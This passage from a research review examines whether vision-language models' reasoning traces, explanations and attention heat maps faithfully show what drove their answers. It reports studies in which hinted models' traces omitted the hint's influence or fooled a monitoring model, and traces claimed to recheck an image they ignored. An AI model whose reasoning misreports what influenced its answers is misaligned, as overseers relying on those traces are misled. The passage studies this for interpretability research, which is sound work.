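The reasoning-trained model's accuracy was 29% without its trace and 70% once it had written one. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the model did little better than chance without the trace. Part of the gap may arise because a model trained to reason first is at a disadvantage when it has to answer immediately. Even so, a gain this large means the trace very likely helps the model reach its answer.

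A trace can affect the answer without giving the real reason for it. In the geometry example, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, the reasoning-trained model of the two, chose the correct 50° when it had to answer at once. It switched to 130° after a first step that only restated the problem. Its mistake about angles on a straight line appeared later in the trace, though it may already have misread the diagram that way when it switched.

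*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the influence of the reasoning trace by keeping the text and changing the image. The researchers prepared 800 pairs of similar images for which the same question has different answers. After a model had reasoned about one image, they swapped in the other, ended the trace with a sentence beginning "Wait, let me check the figure again", and let the model continue. The model processed the new image in full, so it had the information it needed to correct itself. Five volunteers each compared 50 pairs and found the important difference every time.

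The models often missed the change in the chart. In one case, a model had written that the bar for "Burlywood" reached about 8 and the bar for "Salmon" about 5, so Burlywood was not the shortest. In the new chart, Burlywood was the shortest, but the model kept using the old lengths.

In a second test, Shi and colleagues replaced the image with an unrelated one and counted how often the model detected the change. They also ran both tests with a separate user message asking the model to check the image again. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest Qwen3-VL models, in per cent.

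| Model | Accuracy on the new image alone | Accuracy after "let me check" | Accuracy after a user's request | Notices unrelated image after "let me check" | Notices it after a user's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B Instruct | 67.5 | 46.6 | 58.2 | 69.4 | 89.0 |
| 8B Thinking | 75.8 | 36.6 | 67.5 | 53.1 | 91.6 |
| 235B Instruct | 82.8 | 61.3 | 77.9 | 70.4 | 96.8 |
| 235B Thinking | 84.4 | 34.1 | 85.4 | 35.6 | 98.3 |

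The largest reasoning-trained model therefore failed to detect an unrelated image in nearly two thirds of cases, right after a sentence about checking the figure. The added sentence did not cause these failures. Models write such phrases in 87% to 97% of their traces, and when Shi and colleagues swapped the image at a point where a model had written one itself, the two Thinking models got about 35% right.

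A swap like this never happens in ordinary use, and it is not unreasonable for a model to rely on its own notes about an unchanged picture. The result also partly supports the case for words, because the models followed the text of the trace even when the image contradicted it, so the trace strongly influences the answer. The more of the old trace Shi and colleagues kept, the lower the accuracy fell. The experiment does discredit the sentence about checking, which a reader would take as a report of something the model did.

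Shi and colleagues attribute the errors to weak attention to the image. When they doubled the attention weights on image tokens after the swap, the accuracy of the 8B Thinking model rose from 36.6% to 54.8%. But weak attention can't be the whole explanation. In the four layers they examined in the 235B Thinking model, attention to the image was only 1% to 29% higher after a user's request than after the model's own sentence, yet accuracy was 85% after the request and 34% after the model's sentence.

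### Whether the words report what influenced the answer

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tested whether a trace reveals an outside influence by adding misleading hints to the image-only geometry problems. One hint was "A professor at Stanford has indicated the answer is B", where B was wrong. The others were a user's own guess, a leaked exam solution and a line of debugging output. Because the problem was inside the image, the hint was the only text that could favour a particular answer.

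They tested two instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-VL, 7B and 32B) and two reasoning-trained ones (Qwen3-VL-Thinking, 8B and 32B). They used only problems that a model got right in more than half of ten attempts without a hint. The measure of influence was

effect = P(hinted answer, with the hint) − P(hinted answer, without it)

All the hints except the debugging line consistently moved answers toward the wrong option, and the professor had more influence than the user.

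Another model, the monitor, then read the traces for two separate tasks. In one, it was told about the hint and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. In the other, it was not told about any hint and judged whether the answer relied on the image. The researchers scored the monitor on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.25 is chance.

The instruction-tuned models rarely mentioned the hint, so a monitor looking for it did comparatively poorly. Their short traces still revealed the hint's influence. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated an angle of 55°, stated that this was not among the options, and chose the hinted 90°. The monitor that was not told about the hint correctly concluded that the answer did not come from the image.

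The pattern was reversed with the reasoning-trained models. They mentioned the hint more often, so the informed monitor could find it, but their long and fluent traces tended to convince the uninformed monitor that the answer came from the image. In one problem, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking correctly derived a length of 2√3 from the diagram, then chose 6 because the professor had chosen it, and the uninformed monitor classed this answer as based on the image. A second monitor, GPT-5.4-mini, got similar scores on this task in a smaller check.

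In that example, however, the fault lay with the monitor, since the trace gives the professor as the reason for the final choice. The monitor had also been instructed to classify an answer as not relying on the image if the answer contradicted what the model had read in the image. Better monitors might catch such cases, but they could not recover an influence that the trace leaves out, as the instruction-tuned models' traces often did.

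In *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2025) looked for a mismatch between the inputs that contribute to a model's answer and those that contribute to its explanation of that answer. They extended MM-SHAP, their measure of how much each modality contributes to an output, to models that write several words. For each output word, they calculated every input token's contribution and rescaled the contributions so that their sizes added up to 1. They then averaged over all the words, which allowed them to compare the answer with the explanation.

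They tested four VLMs with seven billion parameters, released between October 2023 and August 2024. On questions about photographs, text supplied 85% to 97% of the contributions to the answer. The models used the image more when explaining an answer than when finding it. The share of text was 1 to 30 percentage points lower for explanations, and it fell further when the model reasoned before answering than when it explained afterwards.

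A model with a text share of 85% may still have made substantial use of the picture, since the text includes the question and the instructions, which it needs in order to answer. An explanation that describes a scene also needs more of the image than a one-letter answer does. The shift toward the image between answer and explanation is still a reason for caution, because a description drawn from the image after the fact can misstate how the model decided even if it describes the scene accurately.

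Parcalabescu and Frank also measured self-consistency, by comparing how much each input token contributed to the answer and to the explanation. Their score is 1 if the two patterns are identical, 0 if unrelated and −1 if opposite. On multiple-choice questions about whether a caption fits a picture, the three older models generally scored below zero. The newest, mPLUG-Owl3, scored above zero and had the smallest gap in its use of the image. On questions with free answers, two of the older models also scored above zero. A positive score is only weak evidence of faithfulness, since an explanation can draw on the same tokens as the answer and still misstate what the model did with them.

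More recent models also misjudge what their inputs contribute. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave ten VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, only one of two inputs. Each model had to answer, predict the answer it would give with both inputs, and choose whether the one it had was enough. The researchers then restored the missing input and ran the model again.

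In one of the four tasks, the models named a film's genres from its plot summary and poster. In two others, they received each mathematical problem both as text and as a picture. One of these was to decide whether a function is even or odd, and the other was to find how much can flow through a network. In the last task, the models answered questions about driving scenes, with a car's six cameras divided into two sets of three. The table gives the median over all the models and both choices of missing input.

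| Task | Predicted to change | Actually changed | Changed answers for which the model had called its input insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% | 13.9% |
| Even or odd function | 0% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Network flow | 0% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Driving scenes | 1.8% | 28.7% | 58.6% |

Actual changes outnumbered predicted ones in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, and the other two had no changes. The models mostly failed to flag insufficient input, but when they did flag it, they were usually right. Restoring the missing input changed the answer in a median of 78% of the flagged cases for films and 100% for driving.

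For films, part of the gap comes from strict scoring, because any difference in the list of genres counted as a change. Counting lists with at least 75% overlap as the same lowered the median actual change to 62.9%. The prompt also contributed to the gap, because it told models they could repeat their current answer if the missing input would add nothing. When the researchers removed this remark for two models, the median predicted change for films rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, still far below the actual change. Most of the tests ran with the models' longer reasoning switched off, but two small models gave similar results with it on.

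In the two mathematical tasks, the text and the picture contain the same information, so an ideal solver would not change its answer after receiving the second one. The models nearly always predicted no change, but their predictions may have reflected how the task ought to work instead of how the models would behave.

The models' explanations also misdescribed how they used their inputs when they had both. For films, the explanations implied in 49% of cases that the plot summary alone, but not the poster alone, would have given the same answer. This was true in only 26%. They presented both inputs as necessary in 14% of cases, but neither input alone gave the same answer in 38%. An explanation that names only the plot summary would therefore often leave out the poster's part in the decision.

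### An imperfect explanation can still predict behaviour

Mayne and colleagues respond to such findings by arguing that an explanation can be useful without being complete. In their view, a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of related cases. In a typical pair, the model judged from a short description whether a patient had heart disease, then did the same for a second patient who differed in one or two features, such as age.

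Five other models tried to predict the second judgement, first from the original case and answer alone and then with the explanation as well. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%, and the reasoning traces led to the same conclusion.

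Any sensible explanation might help, even one written by someone who knows nothing about the model's reasoning. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The substitutes produced gains of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. The models' own explanations were better in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This suggests some self-knowledge, but another model could have supplied most of the useful content.

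In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the second judgement wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, though anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would stay on course again.

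These experiments used only text, with features that are easy to list and vary. A photograph has no such list of features, and a model may misread the image before it starts reasoning, so the gains may not carry over to VLMs. The results are also compatible with those of Javadov and colleagues. An explanation that correctly mentions a patient's age can help predict the model's judgement of a similar patient, even if the model would be wrong about how a missing scan would change its answer.

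### Pairing words with marked regions

A sentence and a heat map could make up for each other's weaknesses. At a junction with several traffic lights, the sentence "the light is red" does not identify which light is meant, and a highlight on one light does not give its colour. With both, a person can check against the picture whether the highlighted light is red.

The check is needed because a model can attend to the right region and still describe it wrongly. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models pairs of nearly identical photographs, in which an object had changed colour, moved or disappeared, and asked for the differences. In some examples, the attention map covers the changed object but the text gets it wrong. The paper does not report how often this happened.

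They interpret such cases as rationalisation, in which a plausible story overrides the visual evidence. A simpler possibility is that the model attended to the right region but got the colour wrong. The sentence would then faithfully report that mistake. The map could not show which explanation is correct, because it contains no colour information.

Their measure of faithful reasoning cannot separate these possibilities either, because it compares the text with the photographs, not with the model's internal processing. The best model on this measure, GLM-4.5V, detected that something had changed in 92.5% of pairs but scored only 58.3 out of 100 for its reasoning. Some of that gap may come from text that accurately describes mistaken processing. Lv and colleagues also compared hidden states in faithful and unfaithful cases. The attention steps looked much the same in both, but the small networks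 that follow them changed the hidden states more in the unfaithful cases. If errors in the description arise in those networks, an attention map would not show them.

The driving task in Javadov and colleagues' study gives some support to explanations in words that point to evidence. Each question was labeled with the camera view that contained the answer. The models' accuracy was a median of 28 percentage points higher with the set of cameras that included this view than with the other set. When a model's explanation implied that exactly one set was enough for its answer, it was the right set 97% of the time. When the model was run on each set separately and only one reproduced its answer, that was the right set 87% of the time.

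The test had only 55 questions, and half of a car's cameras is a much larger target than a traffic light. Naming the right cameras also does not prove that the answer depended on them, because a model can predict from the question alone where the evidence should be. Likewise, a sentence that matches a highlighted region does not prove that the decision depended on that region, and the match is even weaker evidence if developers have trained the model's attention toward regions where evidence is expected. If the sentence and highlight are faithful, editing the traffic light from red to green should change the sentence and make the car drive on. If only the sentence changed, it would describe the scene correctly, but something else would have made the car stop.

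## Does the answer change when the marked region is removed?

Supporters of all four positions test explanations by changing the input and checking whether the output changes, but they disagree about what a good explanation must achieve in this test. Their results also seem to conflict. In one 2026 study, removing the regions marked by attention rollout changed a model's answers barely more often than removing random regions. In another 2026 study, rollout ranked a close second among eight explanation methods.

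### Asking about one strip at a time

The result against rollout comes from *AnswerMap*, which compares existing maps with a new kind that needs no access to the model's internals. The method cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips. It shows the model each strip alone and asks whether the strip contains what the user asked about. The model gives a score z to each possible first word of its reply, and the scores for "yes" and "no" yield a probability:

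p = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Each cell of the map lies where a row crosses a column, and its value M is the product of their probabilities:

M = p_row × p_column

Suppose a pedestrian stands in the third row and sixth column, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for that row, 0.8 for that column and 0.1 for every other strip. The pedestrian's cell gets 0.72, the other cells in the row get 0.09, the other cells in the column get 0.08, and the rest get 0.01.

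When one pedestrian is at the upper left and another at the lower right, both rows and both columns get a high probability. The map multiplies the row and column probabilities, so it also wrongly highlights the empty upper right and lower left. *AnswerMap* acknowledges this limit.

The strip method takes 16 runs of the model to map 64 cells. Occlusion, an older method that greys out one cell at a time and measures the effect, takes 65. Since the strip method needs only the probabilities of two words, it also works on closed models, whose attention weights outsiders cannot read. With GPT-6-sol, a query about "a truck number 14 on a snow bank" first produced a map spread over two trucks. Combining grids with different strip widths took 58 runs and narrowed the map to the right truck.

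### What happened when the regions disappeared

For the deletion test, the researchers took questions that Qwen3-VL-4B had answered correctly, greyed out the eight highest-valued cells of each map, and asked the questions again. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed. TextVQA questions are about writing in photographs, and GQA questions are about objects and their relations.

| Map | TextVQA | GQA |
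|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Occlusion | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Relevance propagation (Chefer and colleagues' method) | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| TAM | 33.2 | 8.8 |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Attention, last layer | 18.3 | 4.2 |
| Attention rollout | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Random cells | 8.2 | 4.5 |

In the deletion test, the "best" attention layer did about twice as well as random cells on TextVQA but slightly worse than random on GQA. That layer was chosen because its map agreed most with where the model itself located objects in a different dataset, so another layer might have passed the deletion test more often.

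Attention sinks probably account for much of this poor result, because a map with some of its eight cells on sinks has fewer left for the evidence. In the photographs Fu and colleagues used, when the average attention map missed the object, its peak was on a sink in 90% to 100% of cases. Their map, which corrects for sinks, outperformed Chefer and colleagues' relevance map in all 20 settings of a combined deletion and insertion test. The table is therefore evidence against attention read directly from a layer, but not against every map that can be computed from attention weights.

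Attention read directly from the model has also passed deletion tests in other studies. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, masking the attended regions reduced accuracy far more than masking random ones. In Mann and colleagues' models, masking the 30% most attended patches lowered scores by 8.2 to 11.3 points.

*AnswerMap* also tested whether each map had high values at the spot where the model pointed when asked to locate something. The score is the probability that the map gives the cell containing that spot a higher value than a random cell, so 0.5 is chance. On Qwen3-VL-4B, the strip method scored 0.82 and the best attention layer 0.38. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the best attention layer scored 0.63, the highest of any method except the strip method. The deletion results for the 8B model cover the strip method, occlusion and random cells but not attention, so the paper compares attention with the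 strip method on that model only for pointing.

The strip method's advantage over occlusion nearly disappears on other models. For Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-30B and InternVL3.5-8B, the two methods' deletion results were within a percentage point of each other. The strip method's main benefit on these models is that it needs a quarter as many runs as occlusion.

### Finding the evidence and explaining the answer

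The strip method shows where the model locates something, which may not be why the model gave its answer. The 16 strip questions are run separately from the run that produced the answer. If a car brakes for a red light and an engineer asks the strip questions about a pedestrian, the map will mark the pedestrian, and it would be the same map if the car had driven on.

This weakness doesn't show on TextVQA, because the answer to most of its questions is written somewhere in the picture. Any method that finds the writing will pass the deletion test, just as any map that finds a small object will do well on V\* Bench.

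A check in the appendix of *AnswerMap* supports the objection. The researchers greyed out the whole image to see which questions the model could still answer correctly, then tried to predict which ones from the highest value in each map. The prediction was no better than chance (0.49, against 0.5 for chance). A strong peak therefore shows that the model recognises something in that place, but not that it needed the image to answer. *AnswerMap* also states that its method guarantees reliance on the image. This is true for a position calculated from the map, because the strips differ only in content, but not for a sentence the model generated in the ordinary way.

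The marked regions were often necessary for the model's answer, regardless of why the method marked them. Among questions that the model could not answer without the image, deleting the marked region changed 57.4% of answers.

On POPE, which asks a model whether an object is in the picture, deleting the marked region overturned 41.0% of correct "yes" answers. More surprisingly, it overturned 69.5% of false "yes" answers, where the model had hallucinated the object. Deleting random regions overturned 1.4% and 11.2%, respectively. When the object is absent, the map may be marking whatever misled the model. That is useful to an engineer, but a test of whether the map covers the right object would have missed it.

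### When the text is enough by itself

Ky and colleagues object to deletion tests that change only the image. A map's score is the area under the curve that plots the answer's probability as patches are removed, so a lower score is better.

Suppose that the text and the image each contain everything the model needs. Removing the evidence from the image then has no effect, because the text keeps the probability of the answer at 1. The deletion curve stays flat, and even a perfect map gets a score of 1, the worst possible. The insertion test has the opposite problem. If the model sees the full text, the probability is already 1 before any image patches are restored, so every map, even a random one, gets a perfect score.

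Their example is the question "Is there a tennis racket?" They used a human-drawn box around the racket as an ideal map, but the probability of the answer hardly fell as they removed the contents of the box. They conclude that the test gave a poor score to a good explanation.

The deletion test isn't necessarily unfair when it rejects a map that marks the racket. The box shows where the racket is, but a faithful map has to show what the model used. If the model answered from the question alone, the map is wrong and the test was right to reject it. The test is unfair only if the model did use the racket but could also have relied on another source, as a car can when its camera and LiDAR both detect a pedestrian. The curve is flat in both cases, so it can't show whether the test was unfair.

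The rest of the image, like the text, can suggest the answer after the marked region is removed. A tennis court and a player in mid-serve suggest a racket, and the models that Lan and colleagues tested often reported objects that an editor had replaced with something else. Redundancy between two regions of one image distorts a deletion test in the same way as redundancy between two modalities.

Models often seem able to answer without the image in the benchmarks that researchers use to test explanations. According to The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw*, a Stanford study found that models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro kept 70% to 80% of their benchmark results without any images. Some of that is guesswork, since many benchmarks are multiple-choice. But confident guesses also affect a deletion test that tracks the probability of the model's own answer, because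 that probability will barely change when the marked region is removed.

### Removing evidence from both inputs

Ky and colleagues propose to remove words as well as patches. Their measure, synergistic faithfulness, takes a map that ranks both and removes the top share k of each. It compares four results using the interaction formula for two players:

synergy(k) = f(both removed) − f(patches removed) − f(words removed) + f(nothing removed)

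Here f is the probability of the answer. For a matching insertion formula, the researchers start from a blurred image and a blanked question and restore the top-ranked patches and words. They average each formula over values of k from 0 to 1, then average the two results.

An idealised example shows what leads to a good score on this measure. Every probability is 0 or 1, and k is just large enough that removal guided by a good map eliminates the evidence.

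| The model needs | The map | Nothing removed | Patches removed | Words removed | Both removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs | marks the evidence | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Both inputs | misses it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Either input | marks the evidence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Either input | misses it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The measure works as intended when the model needs both inputs. When either input is enough, the map that marks the evidence scores −1 and the map that misses it scores 0, so the measure has the same problem with redundancy as the test it is meant to replace. It tests whether a map finds evidence that only works in combination. That is reasonable to expect of an explanation of a fused decision, but a faithful map of a redundant decision will score poorly. Ky and colleagues reduce the problem by using three benchmarks whose makers tried to exclude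 questions that text alone can answer.

Eight explanation methods and a random ranking were tested on three small vision-language models (VLMs): LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and a two-billion-parameter InternVL model. AttnLRP, which passes relevance back through both the attention weights and the values, had the highest average score, 0.102. Rollout had 0.101, and Chefer and colleagues' combination of attention and gradients had 0.099. TAM and LLaVA-CAM, two methods designed for VLMs, each had 0.081, and the random ranking had 0.073.

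The random ranking scores above zero because every ranking eventually removes everything. At k = 1, any synergy between the inputs adds the same amount to every map's score, so maps can differ only in how early their rankings capture it.

The differences between methods are small. AttnLRP's lead over random was 0.029, while the scores of individual examples had a standard deviation of about 0.13. Some of that spread comes from differences between models and questions. Ky and colleagues removed those differences with a statistical model and found that the lead was very unlikely to be due to chance. But with thousands of examples, even a slight advantage can be statistically significant, so this result does not mean that AttnLRP's map of a particular image is much better than a random one.

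They attribute the low scores of TAM and LLaVA-CAM to a tendency to mark whatever stands out in a picture. For a question about how many scarfs were in one image, both methods marked a bright red mat. That explanation may be right, but the model itself may have relied on the mat. The measure also depends on how well a method ranks words, so a method that draws good maps of images but ranks words badly will get a low score.

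### Two rankings of the same methods

Ky and colleagues also ran the ordinary insertion and deletion tests on the image and the text separately. For each input, they ranked the methods by insertion score minus deletion score. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.06, or practically none. On MMStar, a benchmark designed to require the image, the correlation was 0.50.

They regard this as a collapse of single-input tests. But with only nine methods to rank, the estimate is rough, and even the 0.50 could have arisen by chance (p = 0.08). There is also no strong reason to expect the two rankings to agree, since a method can rank patches well and words badly.

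One text score looks wrong. A random word order should score about zero, because adding a random half of the words gives the model the same kind of input as removing a random half. But on LLaVA-1.5 and RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, the random order scored −0.63. The cause may be that RePOPE questions share one wording, so a random order that stayed the same across questions would always remove the same words first. Whatever the cause, this part of the text ranking probably reflects something other than the quality of the maps.

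### Why rollout does well in one study and badly in the other

*AnswerMap* changed only the image, while Ky and colleagues changed both the image and the text. This difference would explain the conflict if rollout were bad at finding necessary patches but good at finding combinations of patches and words, but the detailed results that Ky and colleagues published do not support this. The table shows their scores on MMStar.

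| Model | Image only, rollout | Image only, random | Synergy, rollout | Synergy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | −0.002 | 0.003 | 0.078 | 0.068 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.150 | 0.003 | 0.072 | 0.046 |
| InternVL, 2B | 0.212 | −0.005 | 0.249 | 0.172 |

Rollout clearly beat random on LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL, even when only the image changed. On Qwen2.5-VL, it was no better than random on the image test and only slightly better on the synergy test. The other two benchmarks show the same pattern. Rollout's high average comes largely from InternVL. The detailed deletion table in *AnswerMap* is also for a Qwen model, so the two studies roughly agree where they overlap.

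On Qwen2.5-VL, every method scored within 0.01 of zero on the image test, so the test could not separate good maps from bad ones. *AnswerMap* found large differences between methods on Qwen3-VL-4B, possibly because its TextVQA questions usually depend on one small piece of writing. If the question is whether a photograph contains a chair, the model may give the same answer even when much of the picture is damaged.

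Wahba and colleagues also found that the ranking depended on the task when they compared a plain attention map with TAM on six VLMs. TAM maps how strongly the final hidden state at each image patch predicts the answer word. In deletion tests, TAM did better on five of the six models with ImageNet's class names, but plain attention did better on five of the six with VQA 2.0 questions.

The studies also differ in how much they remove and what they measure. *AnswerMap* removed an eighth of the picture and counted changed answers. Wahba and colleagues removed up to 90% and measured the fall in log-probability, while Ky and colleagues removed up to 100% and measured the probability itself. A map that marks the most important patch but ranks the rest badly will do better in the first test than in the other two. An answer's probability can also fall from 0.95 to 0.6 without the answer changing.

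Each ranking therefore applies only to a particular model, task and amount of removal. An engineer who needs an explanation map for a driving model can't choose one from a leaderboard for chat assistants.

### When no single region is necessary

The faithfulness of attention can vary from input to input, even within one model and task. *AnswerMap* cites a 2026 paper by Song and colleagues, *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous*, for this finding and for the finding that often none of the regions a model attends to is necessary by itself.

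Removing a marked region can leave the decision unchanged even when the model used that region. For example, if a car stops at a junction with two red lights and a researcher erases one, the car still stops because of the other. Erasing each light in turn therefore suggests that neither mattered, although together they may be the whole reason for stopping. The result would be the same if the car had stopped for a vehicle ahead, regardless of the lights. To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to erase both lights at once.

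A map of 64 cells has 2,016 pairs to test and 41,664 groups of three. Showing the model each region alone takes less computation and would reveal that either light is enough, which is the best argument for the strip method.

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured how often a VLM's output stays nearly the same when the region a question asks about is blurred. An object detector located the region, and Zhang compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after blurring. Zhang counted the output as nearly unchanged if the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, was below 0.05. A drop in the probability of "yes" from 90% to 78% only just reaches that threshold, so an output can change noticeably and still count as nearly unchanged.

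Blurring the marked region left Qwen3-VL-8B's output nearly unchanged on 41.5% of 200 questions, while blurring the whole image did so on only 6%. So for at least a third of the questions, the image mattered but the region alone did not. Across six VLMs and three benchmarks, the share of answers that barely changed when the region was blurred ranged from 40% to 97%. It was usually highest on HallusionBench, which contains many charts and diagrams. The detector that locates the region is less reliable on these, so some of the highest figures may come from blurring the wrong place.

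Different models tended to be insensitive to removal of the marked region on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 between pairs of models. This suggests that the insensitivity is partly due to the questions and pictures, perhaps because models can often infer the answer from the surrounding scene.

Zhang prefers another explanation, that the vision encoder captures the evidence but the language model fails to use it. For 83 insensitive questions, a simple classifier detected from the encoder's output whether the region had been blurred with 72% to 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' most likely next token changed in only 2% to 11% of these cases. But even if a model detects the blur, its answer need not change if the rest of the scene still supports it. The experiment shows that information about the blur reaches the encoder's output, but it doesn't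 show that the model needed what the blur removed.

### What takes the place of the removed region

The model may also respond to whatever replaces the evidence. To limit this, Ky and colleagues blurred image patches instead of blacking them out, because they feared that black patches would look too unlike the training images. They replaced words with a padding token, which produces questions that no user would write.

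The choice between grey and blur seems to matter little. Using blur instead of grey changed the TextVQA results in *AnswerMap* by at most 1.3 percentage points for any method. In Zhang's test, covering patches of the region instead of blurring it raised the share of insensitive answers from 41.5% to 42%. These similar results don't rule out that both kinds of damage mislead the model in the same way.

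There is some evidence that removing part of an image can mislead the model. *AnswerMap* reports TextVQA questions that Qwen3-VL-4B could still answer correctly with the whole image removed. Greying out just the marked eighth of the picture changed 22% of these answers, compared with 2.4% for random cells. Since the model didn't need the picture to answer correctly, the part that remained must have led it to a different answer. For example, if the name on a famous shop sign is greyed out, the model may read out the sign next door. The test would wrongly count this as proof that the first sign was necessary.

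The strip method has a similar weakness, since a long thin slice of a photograph is an unusual picture. With six strips in each direction, the map's value at the spot where the model pointed was 1.46 standard deviations above the map's average. With 40 strips, it was only 0.22 above, because the strips had become too narrow for the model to recognise much in them.

*V-SEAM* (2025) argues that noise and random masking are imprecise because they disrupt the picture as a whole instead of changing one meaningful thing. Replacing a word in a sentence is far more precise, and the paper proposes equivalent edits to the content of the image.

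Editing an image so that the correct answer changes can make the test stricter than deleting a region. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of images that differ by such an edit and asks the same question about both. In one pair, a model answered "2" to a counting question both times, although 2, the usual number, was wrong for the edited image. After a deletion, a model may keep its answer because other evidence supports it. But if the edit makes the old answer false and the new one visible, an unchanged answer shows that the model did not use the edited detail correctly. It may have missed the detail, or detected it but relied more on what is usual.

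Editing leaves traces and can also produce an unlikely scene, which may itself change the model's answer. Radar returns and LiDAR sweeps are also harder to edit convincingly than photographs, and the edits to data from several sensors have to agree.

Another safeguard is to check that some system can pass the test. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) applied three tests to heat maps from medical VLMs. Two compared the maps with regions that experts had marked on chest X-rays, and the third covered each of 256 patches in turn to see which affected the output. Every VLM failed at least one test, but classifiers trained specifically on chest X-rays passed all three, so the failures reflect a problem with the VLMs or their maps. Only the patch test bears directly on faithfulness, because a map that disagrees with the experts may accurately show that the model relied on the wrong region.

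### A mathematical limit on attribution

Some problems would remain even with better replacements for the missing pixels. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that some popular ways of scoring inputs can be no better than random guessing at predicting how a model will respond when its input changes.

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for a reference input, such as a blank image. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. Shapley values have both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients between the reference input and the actual input.

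Suppose a car's braking score depends only on the distance to a pedestrian, and is 0.1 at a reference distance of 50 metres and 0.9 at 10 metres. A complete method must attribute the difference, 0.8, to the distance, whatever the model does at other distances. One model might brake harder still at 9 metres, while another might peak at 10 metres and then brake much less. Both get the same explanation, so an engineer cannot use it to predict what either car will do if the pedestrian comes a metre closer.

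The theorem shows that completeness and linearity do not ensure that an explanation correctly predicts how a complex model will behave. It does not show that Shapley values are always uninformative. The theorem doesn't apply to raw attention weights, which are neither complete nor linear in this sense, but this does not make them more reliable, since they come with no comparable guarantee.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. To find out whether the car would have braked without the pedestrian, for example, one would remove the pedestrian from every sensor's data and run the model again.

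## Does attention to the right place mean a sound answer?

If an engineer erases a pedestrian from every sensor's data and the car no longer brakes, the pedestrian was necessary for the braking, and a map that highlighted the pedestrian was right about that. But the car may still have misjudged the scene, for example by braking for someone who was walking away from the road. People who use heat maps often confuse the claim that attention helps produce the answer with the claim that sharp or well-placed attention shows the answer can be trusted. Deletion tests can test only the first claim.

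Mann and colleagues call the claim about trust the Attention-Confidence Assumption. In their masking test, hiding the most attended patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 11.3 points for PaliGemma-3B. This supports the more modest claim, although they give no figure for hiding random patches. They then asked whether the shape of the attention map predicts which answers are right.

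### Sharp maps and correct answers

Mann and colleagues averaged the attention heads in each layer into one map and rescaled it to add up to 1. They measured how spread out each map was by its entropy, using the formula that Kang and colleagues applied to cluster sizes, but with each patch's share of the attention. The entropy is 0 if one patch has all the attention, 1.39 if four patches share it equally, and 6.36 if all 576 patches of LLaVA-1.5 do. To count separate bright spots, they also kept the patches that hold the top 30% of the attention, joined those that share an edge into clusters, and subtracted one from the number of clusters, so a single compact spot scores 0.

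Across 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the cluster count. Even at the ends of the confidence intervals farthest from zero, neither measure would account for more than about 0.2% of the variation in whether answers were right.

Part of this result may come from pooling different kinds of question. The set contains 1,000 yes-or-no questions about objects, 90 open-ended questions, and 2,000 about counting and spatial relations. A single bright spot on the attention map is a good sign when the question is whether there is a chair, but a bad one when the model has to count three people. Opposite relations like these can cancel out in a pooled correlation. Questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day is rainy, don't require focused attention. Mann and colleagues found scattered attention in about 22% of the correct answers they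 examined, mostly on such questions.

Averaging over all heads is another weakness, since the sharpest spot on the resulting map may be an attention sink. When the researchers kept only the heads that contributed most directly to the output, the best combination of attention features still explained less than 1% of the variation for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL-7B. For PaliGemma it explained 8%, a correlation of about 0.28, which shows some relationship but one too weak to justify trusting a single answer.

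A model can attend to the right place and still give the wrong answer. Given a picture of three baseball players, LLaVA-1.5 attended to three separate places but answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92. In another case, PaliGemma attended almost entirely to a dog but wrongly answered that it was not wearing a collar. The logit lens, which reads off the model's leading answer at each layer, showed that support for the correct "Yes" rose up to layer 10 and then fell by layer 14, which a heat map of the dog could not have revealed.

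### Predicting errors from hidden states

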